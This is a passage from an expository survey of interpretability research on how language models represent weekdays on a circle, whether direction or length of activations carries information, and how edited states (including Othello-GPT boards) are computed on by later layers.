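| 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.97 |

When the remainder is short, rescaling removes much of the difference between a linear readout and an angle readout, but it has little effect when the remainder is long. For an angle readout, every entry would be 1. Engels and colleagues do not report the length of the remainder in Mistral, so we can't tell which row is closest to that model. Even at m = 3, the signal grows about 17-fold between r = 0.1 and r = 2, so a sweep over this range could still detect a linear readout if it recorded margins.

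Rescaling also shrinks the remainder, by 12 per cent at m = 3 when r goes from 1 to 2.

### What would settle the question

The most useful addition would be the logits of all seven days and of an unrelated word at each position. This would need no extra runs, because the model already computes these logits to produce the winner. A researcher could then plot the margin against the radius at each weekday's angle. A flat line would favour an angle readout, and a line that rises in proportion to the rescaled signal would favour a linear one. With more than 25 layers between the edit and the output, Mistral's margin could instead rise at first and then level off.

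If the margin did rise, the researcher would need to check that the plane, not the shrinking remainder, caused the rise. They could leave r at 1 and add a vector in a random direction at right angles to everything else. With m = 3, a vector of length 1.73 shrinks the rescaled remainder by the same 12 per cent as doubling the radius does, without making the plane's signal larger. Repeating this with many random directions would show how much of the change in margin comes from rescaling alone.

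It would also help to use a more natural remainder. The researcher could average only the seven prompts that share a duration, so that the edited position no longer conflicts with the rest of the question. The researcher also needs to measure how much the radius naturally varies. If the radii of ordinary weekday activations in Mistral range from 0.7 to 1.3, for example, then the inner and outer rings of the map are off-distribution, but many of the positions near the circle are not, at least in radius.

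It would also help to record the activation at the final position just after layer 17, where the copied day has arrived. The final logits depend on both reading the day and adding the duration, so either step could make the margin level off, and this activation would help to separate the two. If the activation changes with the radius but the margin doesn't, the information about the radius survives the copying and is lost later.

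The published maps cover one layer of one model on one task, and the model gives the wrong answer on a quarter of the 28 unedited prompts behind them. The month questions would be a better test for Llama, which got all but one of them right. Its weekday questions would also be useful, because its strong preference for Tuesday and Thursday should make the winning day depend on the radius if the readout is linear. Sweeping the autoencoder's plane at layer 8 of Mistral would show whether the pattern depends on the fitted probe.

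Gupta and colleagues have since swept a similar polar grid in Llama-3.1-8B, measuring sensitivity instead of the winning day. They computed how strongly a small change to the layer 2 activation at each grid position would affect the layer 28 activation. Sensitivity was lowest along seven spokes running outwards from the weekdays, and higher between them. A purely linear readout would be equally sensitive everywhere, apart from the effects of rescaling, so the spokes are evidence against one. They don't show that the radius is irrelevant, because small effects at each step along a spoke could still add up to a large change in the margin.

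## Are positions between and inside the weekdays meaningful to the model?

In tests so far, positions between two weekdays on the circle seem to have no meaning of their own. Positions inside the circle are different, because Llama-3.1-8B's activations move towards the centre when a sentence leaves the day uncertain. Most of the evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested an earlier suggestion that the circle represents time continuously.

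### A clock for the week?

Engels and colleagues found that, in most of their data, the days sat at the corners of a heptagon, with nothing on the arcs between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and plotted the layer 30 activations in the plane of the plain weekday names. The early version of each day lay slightly towards the day before, and the late version slightly towards the day after. "Morning" and "evening" had a similar effect. They concluded that Mistral can place intermediate times where we would expect them on the circle.

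If the circle worked like a clock for the whole week, each day would take up 51.4 degrees and each hour 2.1 degrees. If each weekday's point marked noon, the position halfway between Monday and Tuesday would mean midnight.

But the seven weekdays can form a circle even if the positions between them mean nothing. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* distinguishes two kinds of feature that can produce such a circle. A value-coding feature is a number that a linear function can recover from the activation, such as a city's longitude. In one experiment, a small network learned the relative directions of pairs of US cities, and a linear probe fitted to some of the cities then put the others in the right places on the map. In that network, a point between two cities stands for a place between them. A presence-coding feature only records whether something is the case, such as whether the word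 is "Monday". Seven of these can form a circle because of which words occur together in text, and a point between two of them need not stand for anything.

### Sensitivity across the disc

To map the seven spokes of low sensitivity, Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They edited the activation at the weekday in layer 2 and recorded the activation at the full stop in layer 28. The edited activation was

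x = a + [μ + r(σ(u) − μ)] − c

Here a is the original activation, c is the average activation for the day in the sentence, and μ is the centre of the seven weekday averages. σ(u) is the point at position u on the curve fitted through those averages. The expression in square brackets is the target, which is on the curve when r = 1 and at the centre when r = 0. To turn Monday into Tuesday, for example, the edit subtracts Monday's average and adds Tuesday's. The rest of the original activation stays in place, whereas Engels and colleagues replaced it with an average in their sweep. The researchers tested a grid of 56 positions around the ring and 17 radii from 0 to 1.6 on each of 70 sentences.

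At each position they calculated the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each entry of the later activation changes with each entry of the edited one. In Llama both activations have 4,096 entries, so the table has nearly 17 million. The Jacobian's norm is the square root of the sum of the squared rates. A low norm means small changes to the edited activation in random directions have little effect on the later one.

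The spokes are the lines along which this norm was lowest. Gupta and colleagues also measured the response to small pushes in particular directions. The table gives the sensitivity at positions on the ring itself, between the days, divided by the sensitivity at the days. A value of 1 means the two are equal.

| Direction of the push | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
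| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, at right angles to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions (the norm) | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The contrast in the norm is small because the norm covers all 4,096 directions, and few of them have much to do with weekdays. The contrast along the ring is large in Llama and Mistral but modest in GPT-2 XL, where the other three measures show almost no contrast.

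Neither an angle readout nor a linear one would produce this pattern. On the idealised circle, moving a small distance ε along the ring changes the logit of day k by −ε·sin(θ − φ_k) under both readouts. The squares of these seven changes add up to 3.5ε² at every angle, so both readouts would be equally sensitive at Monday and halfway to Tuesday. The spokes therefore suggest further processing that reduces small departures from a weekday and magnifies differences near the boundary between two weekdays.

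The second row of the table gives only the ratio between the response to a change of radius between the days and the response to one at the days, not the size of either response. A readout could depend heavily on the radius and still have a ratio near 1.

### Steps early in the model, a slope near the end

When Gupta and colleagues moved the weekday activation all the way round the ring at layer 2, the model's predictions changed in steps. They stayed almost constant near Monday, changed quickly on the way to Tuesday and then stayed almost constant again.

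Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, had found that probability passed smoothly from each day to the next in the same model. They made their edits at layer 28, at the last position of a question, where the model is about to answer. Gupta and colleagues obtained both results using the same prompts, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" The output changed in steps when they edited the weekday at layer 2, and smoothly when they edited the answer position at layer 28. They argue that a late edit feeds almost directly into the logits, while an early one passes through many layers that can amplify some differences and suppress others.

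This comparison changes both the position and the layer, which was hard to avoid because edits to each position work only at certain layers. Edits to the weekday position produced the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14 but never did by layer 22, by which point the information had moved elsewhere. Edits to the answer position never succeeded before layer 18.

*Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) provides better evidence that the number of layers matters. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in the last token, blended the two activations at that token in GPT-2 Large, and followed the result through the model. For some pairs, the outcome changed in a sudden step that became sharper with every extra layer between the edit and the measurement. The step disappeared when they froze the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process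 every position separately.

Steps in the probabilities could arise simply from the conversion of logits to probabilities, which can turn a smooth change into a step. Suppose each day's logit is 20·cos(θ − φ_k), which varies smoothly with the angle. A quarter of the way from Monday to Tuesday, Monday's logit is still 3.9 higher than Tuesday's, which makes Monday almost 50 times as probable. At three-quarters of the way, the odds are reversed. This conversion is unlikely to be the main cause here, because it also follows the layer 28 edits, and those gave a smooth result.

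The weekday logits could also cause the higher sensitivity between days. Somewhere between Monday and Tuesday the model has to switch its prediction from one day name to the other, and this switch alone could raise the sensitivity there. Gupta and colleagues tested this by giving zero probability to 14 weekday tokens, each day's name with and without a space before it. The remaining changes in the output were much smaller but still had seven peaks. Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same pattern, which was strongest in tokens unrelated to weekdays. The day-name logits did not follow this pattern, since each changed most near its own day. Weekday predictions therefore account for much of the size of the effect, but something else in the output also changes at every boundary.

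### The hour is mostly off the ring

The steps show how the model processes an intermediate position, but that position could still have a meaning in natural text, most obviously the time of day. Using sentences such as "It was late night on Monday", Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shifts that Engels and colleagues had seen. The shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the full circle represented one week, 6.3 degrees would be about three hours. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", produced shifts of similar size.

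The model does represent the hour, but mostly in directions outside the plane of the weekday ring. In 210 sentences that combined clock times with weekdays, the direction of greatest variation accounted for 19.5 per cent of the total, and differences between hours made up 99 per cent of the variation along it. The weekday ring lay in the next two directions, at right angles to the first.

Even a small shift along the ring might affect what the model predicts, so the researchers tested this with edits. They used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted, counting 625 ways of writing a time. They chose 12 sentence openings for which the model did not already strongly favour one hour, and combined each with all seven days. They then compared three edits of equal length:

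- **Along the ring**, up to halfway to the next or previous day: the predicted hour moved by less than 0.02, or just over a minute.
- **In a random direction** at right angles to the ring: less than 0.03 hours.
- **Along the difference between "late" and "early" activations**, after removing the part that lay along the ring: 1.8 hours earlier in one direction and 1.1 hours later in the other.

If positions on the ring encoded the time within the week, the first edit should have moved the hour by up to twelve. The third edit shows that the prompts could reveal a change in the hour and that the model was not ignoring edits of that length. The researchers also set the displacement again at every layer from 2 to 28, so the layers in between could not simply remove it. This is strong evidence that Llama does not read the time of day from the ring, although the activations shift slightly around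 it.

### Natural activations between the days

A broader way to look for meaning between the days is to check whether ordinary text produces activations there. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 excerpts from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. Each excerpt was 16 tokens long and ended in a weekday. They used about a third of the excerpts to find the weekday plane at layer 28 and the rest for the test.

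Activations appear at first to fill the spaces between the weekdays. An activation was typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from the average for its own weekday, and the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart, so the clouds of activations for different days overlap.

Most of the scatter came from the preceding words shifting all seven days alike. To remove that shift, the researchers took each excerpt, such as one ending "said in a statement Thursday", and made six more versions ending in the other days. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23, and the activations separated into seven clusters. The squared scatter fell to about an eighth of its original value. If the context had moved each day independently, subtracting the average would have left six-sevenths of it.

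Context therefore mostly moves the whole ring of weekdays, and changes its size somewhat, without rotating it. An activation that appears to lie between Monday and Tuesday may be an ordinary Monday in a context that has shifted all seven days.

A position between two weekdays may be off-distribution in a given sentence even if many raw activations lie there. Their contexts shifted those activations there, and an edit that moves an activation to the same place without changing the rest of the context may create a combination the model never produces. It is fairer to compare the edited activation with the activations for the other six weekdays in the same sentence.

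### Uncertainty moves the state inwards

The remaining possibility is that a point between two weekdays represents uncertainty about which day is meant. For example, the model might use a point between Monday and Tuesday when a sentence makes them equally likely.

Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The wording had five levels, ranging from always on the first day and never on the second, to sometimes on both, to never on the first and always on the second. They used every pair of days in both orders with 32 endings, which made 6,720 sentences, and read Llama's layer 28 activation at the full stop. Since every sentence named two days, mentioning a second day could not alone explain a difference between the levels.

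A simple hypothesis is that when the two days are equally likely, the model averages their points. On the idealised circle, the average would lie at the angle halfway between the days, and its distance from the centre would depend on how far apart the days are.

| Days apart | Radius of the average | Reduction in radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 78% |

Llama's activations did not fit this hypothesis, under which an even split between Monday and Wednesday would look like a weak Tuesday. At the even split, they were 21 to 27 per cent closer to the centre than in sentences that settled on one day. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the fitted ring's radius. The distance from the nearest spoke stayed about the same, at 0.19 and 0.22 of a day, because the activations formed two groups, one near each candidate day's spoke, rather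 than spreading over the arc between them. When the wording favoured the other candidate day, 76 to 95 per cent of them lined up with that day's spoke, and they moved outwards again as the stated confidence grew.

The same pattern appeared with five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including odds and percentages, although neighbouring days were too close together for the two groups to separate clearly. Odds and percentages put the activations nearer the centre than verbal expressions did. The radius therefore depends on the wording as well as the degree of confidence, so a researcher could not read a probability directly from it.

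A point between two days could still mean uncertainty at the answer position. The test looked only at the full stop, where the model has just processed text about a flight. When the model is about to answer a calendar question, it may be uncertain between Thursday and Friday, and the smooth results from late edits show that a state between the two can produce a divided prediction there. Reading the activations at the answer position on questions that are difficult for the model would show whether such states occur without an edit.

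### What this changes about edits to the radius

In the uncertainty test, Llama produces states on a weekday's spoke at about three-quarters of the usual distance from the centre. An edit that moves a confident state inwards to that distance may therefore create a state close to one the model already produces without editing. This weakens the objection that training never shaped the model's response to other radii, at least for moderate changes.

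If later layers use the radius as a sign of confidence, shortening it should leave the top-ranked day unchanged but reduce its lead over the other days. A map showing only the top-ranked day at each position would not show that change.

In the uncertainty test, however, the researchers only measured the radius. It may vary with confidence without later layers using it, just as the activation moves slightly round the ring with the time of day although the predicted hour doesn't depend on that movement. To test this, a researcher could take a sentence such as "Always on Monday, never on Tuesday, her flight leaves", shorten the radius at the full stop in a middle layer, and then ask which day the flight leaves. If later layers use the radius as information about confidence, the probability of Monday should fall towards its value for "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday". Changing the activation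 by the same amount in a random direction would be a control.

We can't assume the result applies to the weekday sweep either. The sweep changed Mistral's activations at the weekday's position in layer 5, while the link with confidence was found in Llama, at a later position and in a much later layer. The link may also be less common in ordinary writing than in short sentences about flights. In the FineWeb excerpts, the ring at positions after the weekday was roughly a tenth of its size at the weekday, and the day was hard to recover from those positions.

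### How far the result reaches

Gupta and colleagues claim that the arcs between the days don't correspond to meaningful intermediate states, though they don't regard the circle itself as spurious. They accept that the high sensitivity on those arcs could depend on which curve they fitted, but point out that researchers who interpret or steer models with such curves face the same problem.

They are also cautious about the spokes, because it isn't clear what causes low-sensitivity regions or whether they reliably mark natural states. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that low sensitivity at a single point does not separate natural activations from artificial ones, but that a barrier of high sensitivity between two activations does. By that standard, the sensitivity peaks between the weekdays are better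 evidence for separate states than the low sensitivity at the weekdays.

Weekdays may also be an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, because there are only seven and each has its own name. Calendar arithmetic doesn't need anything in between, particularly if the model turns days into whole numbers and adds them, as Feucht and colleagues found. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing colour, which varies continuously. People write about shades between blue and green, so training could lead the model to use the space between the two.

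## Is information carried by direction or by length?

In the language models studied so far, the direction of an activation usually has more effect than its length on which token is most likely. Length can still change an edited model's token probabilities and fluency, and some small recurrent networks store information by magnitude. Most of this evidence concerns the length of the whole activation, not its radius within the weekday plane.

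### Splitting an edit in two

An activation h is its length ‖h‖ multiplied by its direction ĥ, a vector of length one. A researcher who wants to move h towards a target activation t can change one of these and keep the other:

- **Direction edit:** h′ = ‖h‖ t̂
- **Length edit:** h′ = ‖t‖ ĥ

For example, h = (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), and t = (12, 5) has length 13 and direction (0.92, 0.38). The direction edit gives (4.62, 1.92), which points the same way as t but still has length 5. The length edit gives (7.8, 10.4), which has length 13 but points the same way as h.

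Changing the radius within a plane also changes the direction of the whole activation, so it is not a length edit in this sense. Suppose the weekday part of an activation has length 1 and the rest, which is at right angles to it, has length 3. Doubling the weekday part makes the whole activation only 14 per cent longer but turns it by 15 degrees, so the edit mostly changes its direction.

The distinction between direction and length matters because the model rescales activations before each layer. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced a common form of this rescaling, RMSNorm, and showed that multiplying its whole input by a constant leaves its output unchanged. A layer therefore receives the same input whether the activation is h or 2h.

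A length edit in the middle of a model can still have an effect because each layer adds its output to the activation as it was before rescaling, as the equations in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) show. If the next layer adds (2, 0) to h = (3, 4), the result is (5, 4), which lies 39 degrees from the first axis. If a researcher doubles h first, the layer still adds (2, 0), but the result is (8, 8), which lies at 45 degrees, so the length edit has changed the direction of the next layer's result.

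### Months, angle and depth

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, tried direction and length edits on the 144 month questions from Engels and colleagues, such as "Two months from May is". Llama 3.1 8B answered 95 per cent correctly, Mistral 7B 85 per cent and Qwen 2.5 7B 70 per cent.

Haim and McNamee began with ordinary edits, which change direction and length together. An input-centred edit takes the activation at the starting month, subtracts the average activation for that month and adds the average for another. An output-centred edit does the same at the last token of the prompt, using averages over the prompts for which the model predicts each month. They measured how far each edit raised the new answer's logit relative to the old one's. Input-centred edits worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and output-centred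 edits in the last third. Editing the interval instead of the month worked in the same early layers, and questions about weekdays and clock times showed the same switch from input-centred to output-centred edits.

They then tested direction and length separately. Replacing only the direction of the last token's activation with the new month's average direction moved the logits strongly towards the new answer in the late layers. Replacing only its length with the new month's average length had almost no effect at any layer.

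The result for length is weaker than it looks. The edit changes the length only by the difference between two averages, which may be tiny. Averaging the results could also hide an effect on confidence. Suppose activations for May are 10 per cent longer than those for June, and extra length scales up all the logits. Changing June to May would increase the old answer's lead and changing May to June would reduce it, so the two effects would roughly cancel in the average.

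At the starting month, neither the direction edit nor the length edit did much, even in early layers where changing both together worked, which is puzzling. The direction edit also removes whatever is specific to the prompt, which the ordinary edit leaves in place. That may not explain why the direction edit had so little effect, because Engels and colleagues still changed the answer when they replaced most of the activation with an average in early layers. Setting both direction and length to the new month's averages would show whether they affect the answer only in combination.

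### Does length act like a temperature?

Haim and McNamee suggest a reason why direction decides the answer. If h is the final activation and W is the matrix that produces the logits, then

probabilities = softmax(Wh) = softmax(‖h‖ · Wĥ)

where softmax is the function that converts logits into probabilities. The direction sets the logits' proportions, and the length multiplies them all by the same number. People who generate text from a language model often divide its logits by a number called the temperature, so length would act as an inverse temperature. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Doubling the length doubles the logits and changes the probabilities to 87, 12 and 2 per cent, but the same token wins.

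This derivation leaves out the final normalisation, which comes just before W. With that step included, doubling the final activation does not change the probabilities. Changing the length of the part that affects W's output, relative to the rest of the activation, can change them.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) identifies neurons that work this way. These "entropy neurons" are in the last layer and write almost entirely in directions that W barely reads. Suppose the part of the vector that W reads has length 4 and the rest has length 3, so the whole vector has length 5. After rescaling to length 1, the readable part has length 0.8. If a neuron increases the rest to 7.5, the whole vector has length 8.5, and the readable part shrinks to 0.47 after rescaling. All the logits shrink in proportion, which makes the model less confident but hardly changes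 their order.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value, both with the normalisation free to adjust and with it held fixed. For six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, much of the effect on the model's loss (its average penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability) depended on the normalisation. For 100 random neurons, the normalisation made no significant difference. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 Medium, where ablating three entropy neurons reduced the entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) by over 3 per cent but changed the loss by only 0.1 per cent.

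In this case, longer activations go with lower confidence, the opposite of what the inverse-temperature formula predicts. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also reports that longer activations went with higher output entropy in the last quarter of the layers of four models, with rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.67. Difficult text could raise both length and entropy, so the correlation alone does not show that length causes uncertainty.

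### Edits of equal size

A direction edit may do more damage than a length edit simply because it moves the activation further. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, therefore made both edits move it the same distance δ. The length edit multiplies h by 1 + δ/‖h‖ or 1 − δ/‖h‖. The direction edit rotates h, in a random direction, by the angle

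θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For h = (3, 4) and δ = 1, the length edit multiplies h by 1.2 or 0.8, and the direction edit rotates it by 11.5 degrees.

They edited every token in eight middle layers of Pythia-410M, where activations typically have lengths of 15 to 25. With δ = 1, rotation raised the loss by 0.368 and the length edit by 0.009. With δ = 5, the increases were 3.76 and 0.70, from a starting loss of 4.11.

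A grammar test gave the opposite result. It measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a sentence like "The dogs run" than to one like "The dogs runs". Without edits, the model did so 89.5 per cent of the time. With δ = 5, accuracy fell to 87.9 per cent after rotation and to 69.1 per cent after the length edit. Rotation hardly affected this choice, although it had badly damaged the model's predictions in general.

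The pattern also depends on the model. In TinyLlama, small length edits raised the loss about five times as much as rotations did. Vardhan and Teja think the likely cause is the type of normalisation (TinyLlama uses RMSNorm and Pythia uses LayerNorm), though the models differ in other ways too.

### Steering with separate controls

Random rotations show how fragile a model is, but not where it represents a particular concept. *Angular Steering* (2025) argues that normalisation makes direction the core unit of representation, and that steering should therefore rotate activations without changing their length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this view in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used one dataset on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment.

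They first trained linear probes to recognise each concept from whole activations, from activations rescaled to length 1, and from length alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, rescaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Probes trained on length alone scored 45 to 58 per cent, close to chance. On one sentiment dataset, probes for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.5 per cent with whole activations, 92.4 per cent with rescaled activations and 53.4 per cent with length alone. This is good evidence that direction carries the concepts, but probes do not show what later layers use.

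For the steering experiments, Aparin and Gaintseva took the difference between the average activations for positive and negative examples and scaled it to length 1, which gave a concept direction s. Let v be the direction of whatever remains of h after removing its s part. Their edit is

h′ = β‖h‖(γs + √(1 − γ²)·v)

The number γ sets how closely the activation points along s, and β multiplies its length. If h = (3, 4) and s = (1, 0), then v = (0, 1). Setting γ to 0.8 gives (4, 3) when β = 1 and (4.8, 3.6) when β = 1.2.

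The edit was applied to every token, at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. The gain on the concept task was measured in percentage points. Fluency was measured by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its value without steering.

| γ | β | Perplexity | Gain on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.76 | 6.5 |
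| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.69 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.82 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.98 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.21 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 262.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | 151.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 83.5 | 4.8 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the length controls stability. Length had the clearest effect at γ = 0.7, where making activations 20 per cent longer cut perplexity by almost half. But perplexity was still 84 times its normal level, so the model remained badly damaged, and steering this strongly also gained less on the task than steering at 0.3. At 0.3, where steering worked well and did moderate damage, length hardly mattered. Length also had some effect on the task, since the gain at γ = 0.7 was twice as large with the longest activations as with the shortest.

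They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information besides the concept. But normalisation rescales the activation before each later layer reads it, so making the activation 20 per cent longer has the same effect as shrinking everything the later layers add to it by a sixth. Those layers are responding to a distorted activation, so the benefit may instead come from weakening their response.

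### A network that stores order by magnitude

Direction does not have to be the main carrier of information in a neural network. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps everything it needs in a single memory vector. The researchers trained GRUs to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order.

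The smallest networks learned a layered code, which Csordás and colleagues compare to an onion. Each token has one direction wherever it occurs, and its position determines how strongly the network writes it into memory. In their simplified version, the first token has strength 1, the second 0.4, the third 0.16 and so on. Suppose token A is (1, 0) and token B is (0, 1). The sequence B, A, A then gives the memory

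(0, 1) + 0.4(1, 0) + 0.16(1, 0) = (0.56, 1)

B has the larger entry, so the network outputs B and subtracts it, leaving (0.56, 0). It then outputs A and subtracts 0.4 of A, leaving (0.16, 0), and outputs A again. The code works because the next token always outweighs all the later ones combined.

Doubling the memory's length without changing its direction breaks this code. The memory becomes (1.12, 2), and the network still outputs B first. Subtracting B leaves (1.12, 1), so the network outputs A next, but subtracting 0.4 of A leaves (0.72, 1), and the network wrongly outputs B again. A researcher who recorded only the first token would miss the error.

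To test for the layered code in trained GRUs, Csordás and colleagues tried to replace one token in the memory. They learned a vector e for each token and a scale s_j for each position j, then applied the edit

h′ = h + s_j(e_new − e_old)

They compared this with edits based on the assumption that each position, or each pair of neighbouring tokens, has its own subspace. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

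| Entries in the memory | Subspace for each position | Subspace for each pair | Layered edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The layered edit also works on large networks, which do have separate subspaces, so its success alone does not prove that a network uses the layered code. The case that the small networks use it also depends on the failure of the subspace edits. The same search for subspaces reached 95 per cent for pairs in networks with 64 entries that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the sequence, which suggests that the failure was not due to a weak search. Those networks could not remove one token at a time, and they learned a different code.

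Other evidence also supports the layered code. In a small network, the gates that admit new tokens to memory close gradually and together, as this code requires. In networks with 64 entries, a linear probe recovered only 1 per cent of the sequences, while a probe that removed tokens in order recovered 97 per cent.

Limited space probably explains why the small networks learned this code. A separate direction for each of 30 tokens in each of nine positions would require 270 distinguishable directions in a memory with 64 entries, while the layered code needs only 30. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar codes could arise in transformers but did not test any transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists their result among the counterexamples to the view that networks represent every feature as a direction.

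### Which output did the researcher record?

Shrinking or stretching all of a transformer's logits together changes the probabilities but not their order, so a researcher who records only the most likely token can miss the effect of length. Entropy neurons change the probabilities in this way. The effect of length on fluency depends on how far the researcher has already rotated the activation. In the small GRUs, length affects which token is most likely, but only after the first output.

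These experiments don't settle whether a model uses the radius of the weekday circle. Changing that radius mostly changes the direction of the whole activation rather than its length, so the failure of a length edit on the whole activation is not evidence that the radius has no effect.

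## What does the model go on to compute from an edited state?

An edit can change a model's answer without changing anything the model uses to compute it. Suppose the prompt is "Two days from Monday is", and an edit changes the answer from Wednesday to Friday. The edit may have replaced Monday with Wednesday, with later layers adding two days, or it may only have raised the logit for "Friday". We can test this by applying the same edit with a duration of five days. The model should answer Monday if it starts from Wednesday, but should still answer Friday if the edit only raised that logit.

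This test suits off-distribution edits because it requires only a rule for what should follow from the edited state under each operation, not a natural example of that state. Games and algebra have such rules.

### Boards that no game can reach

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model was trained only on lists of squares such as "E3", without a board or the rules, yet in new games its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

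The researchers then looked for the board in the model's activations with a small non-linear probe, which could classify a square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. To edit the board, they chose a square and used gradient descent to change the activation so that the probe would classify that square differently. They repeated the edit at the latest move in five successive layers, because a single edit would have left later layers with access to unedited information, and the next layer sometimes restored the original disc.

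Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If N moves were legal on the edited board, the researchers took the model's N highest-ranked moves, then counted how many of those were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. They tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't.

| Edited boards | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
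| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The edit is unlikely to produce this result by directly favouring certain squares, because which moves become legal depends on the other discs, and the editing procedure uses only the board decoded by the probe. The later layers must therefore compute the new legal moves from the edited board. Edits confined to the deepest layers support this reading. If edits acted directly on the output, they should have worked well there, but they changed the decoded board without changing the predictions to match. Li and colleagues conclude that too little computation remained to use the new board.

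Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description of the same board in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*: Othello-GPT represents each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a linear probe for black and white reached only 75 per cent accuracy, while one for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent.

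With this description, an edit only has to add a vector in one of those three directions. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Nanda and colleagues also erased discs, which never happens in Othello because played discs stay on their squares. The edited board then contradicts the list of moves in the prompt, but the errors still fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later reported in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that seven other language models, including Mistral and Llama 2, also learn the board's layout when trained on Othello.

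### Other routes to a legal move

These edits are good evidence that later layers use the board, but they don't establish that the model always computes its moves from it. If it did, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct moves often appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Board edits still worked after move 30, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without them, so the model can respond to an edited board even in positions where it may have computed the moves another way.

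In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested Othello models on new tasks. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. A model organised around the board should treat games that lead to the same board alike, and should usually tell different boards apart. Instead, the models' labels tended to depend on the set of legal next moves, which different boards can share. This result is compatible with the edits, since a model could use the board to find legal moves and still rely mainly on those moves when it learns something new. But it weakens the broader claim that the model understands its world as a board.

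A separate study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), examined how the later layers get from the board to the moves. It fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from the board. A typical rule might be that a neuron is active when one square is empty, the next on the diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own, which makes the empty square a legal move. In layer 5, these trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

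Singh and colleagues then set the neurons for one line of discs to zero. For squares away from the centre, a move's logit changed by 1.85 on average when that line made the move legal, and by 0.68 when a different line did. But the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in only 7.7 per cent of cases, so they conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

The rules they found may help explain why unreachable boards caused so little trouble. A board can be impossible as a whole while most of its lines are familiar. If the neurons check one line at a time, the combination that makes the board impossible may never affect them.

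### A register that contradicts the text

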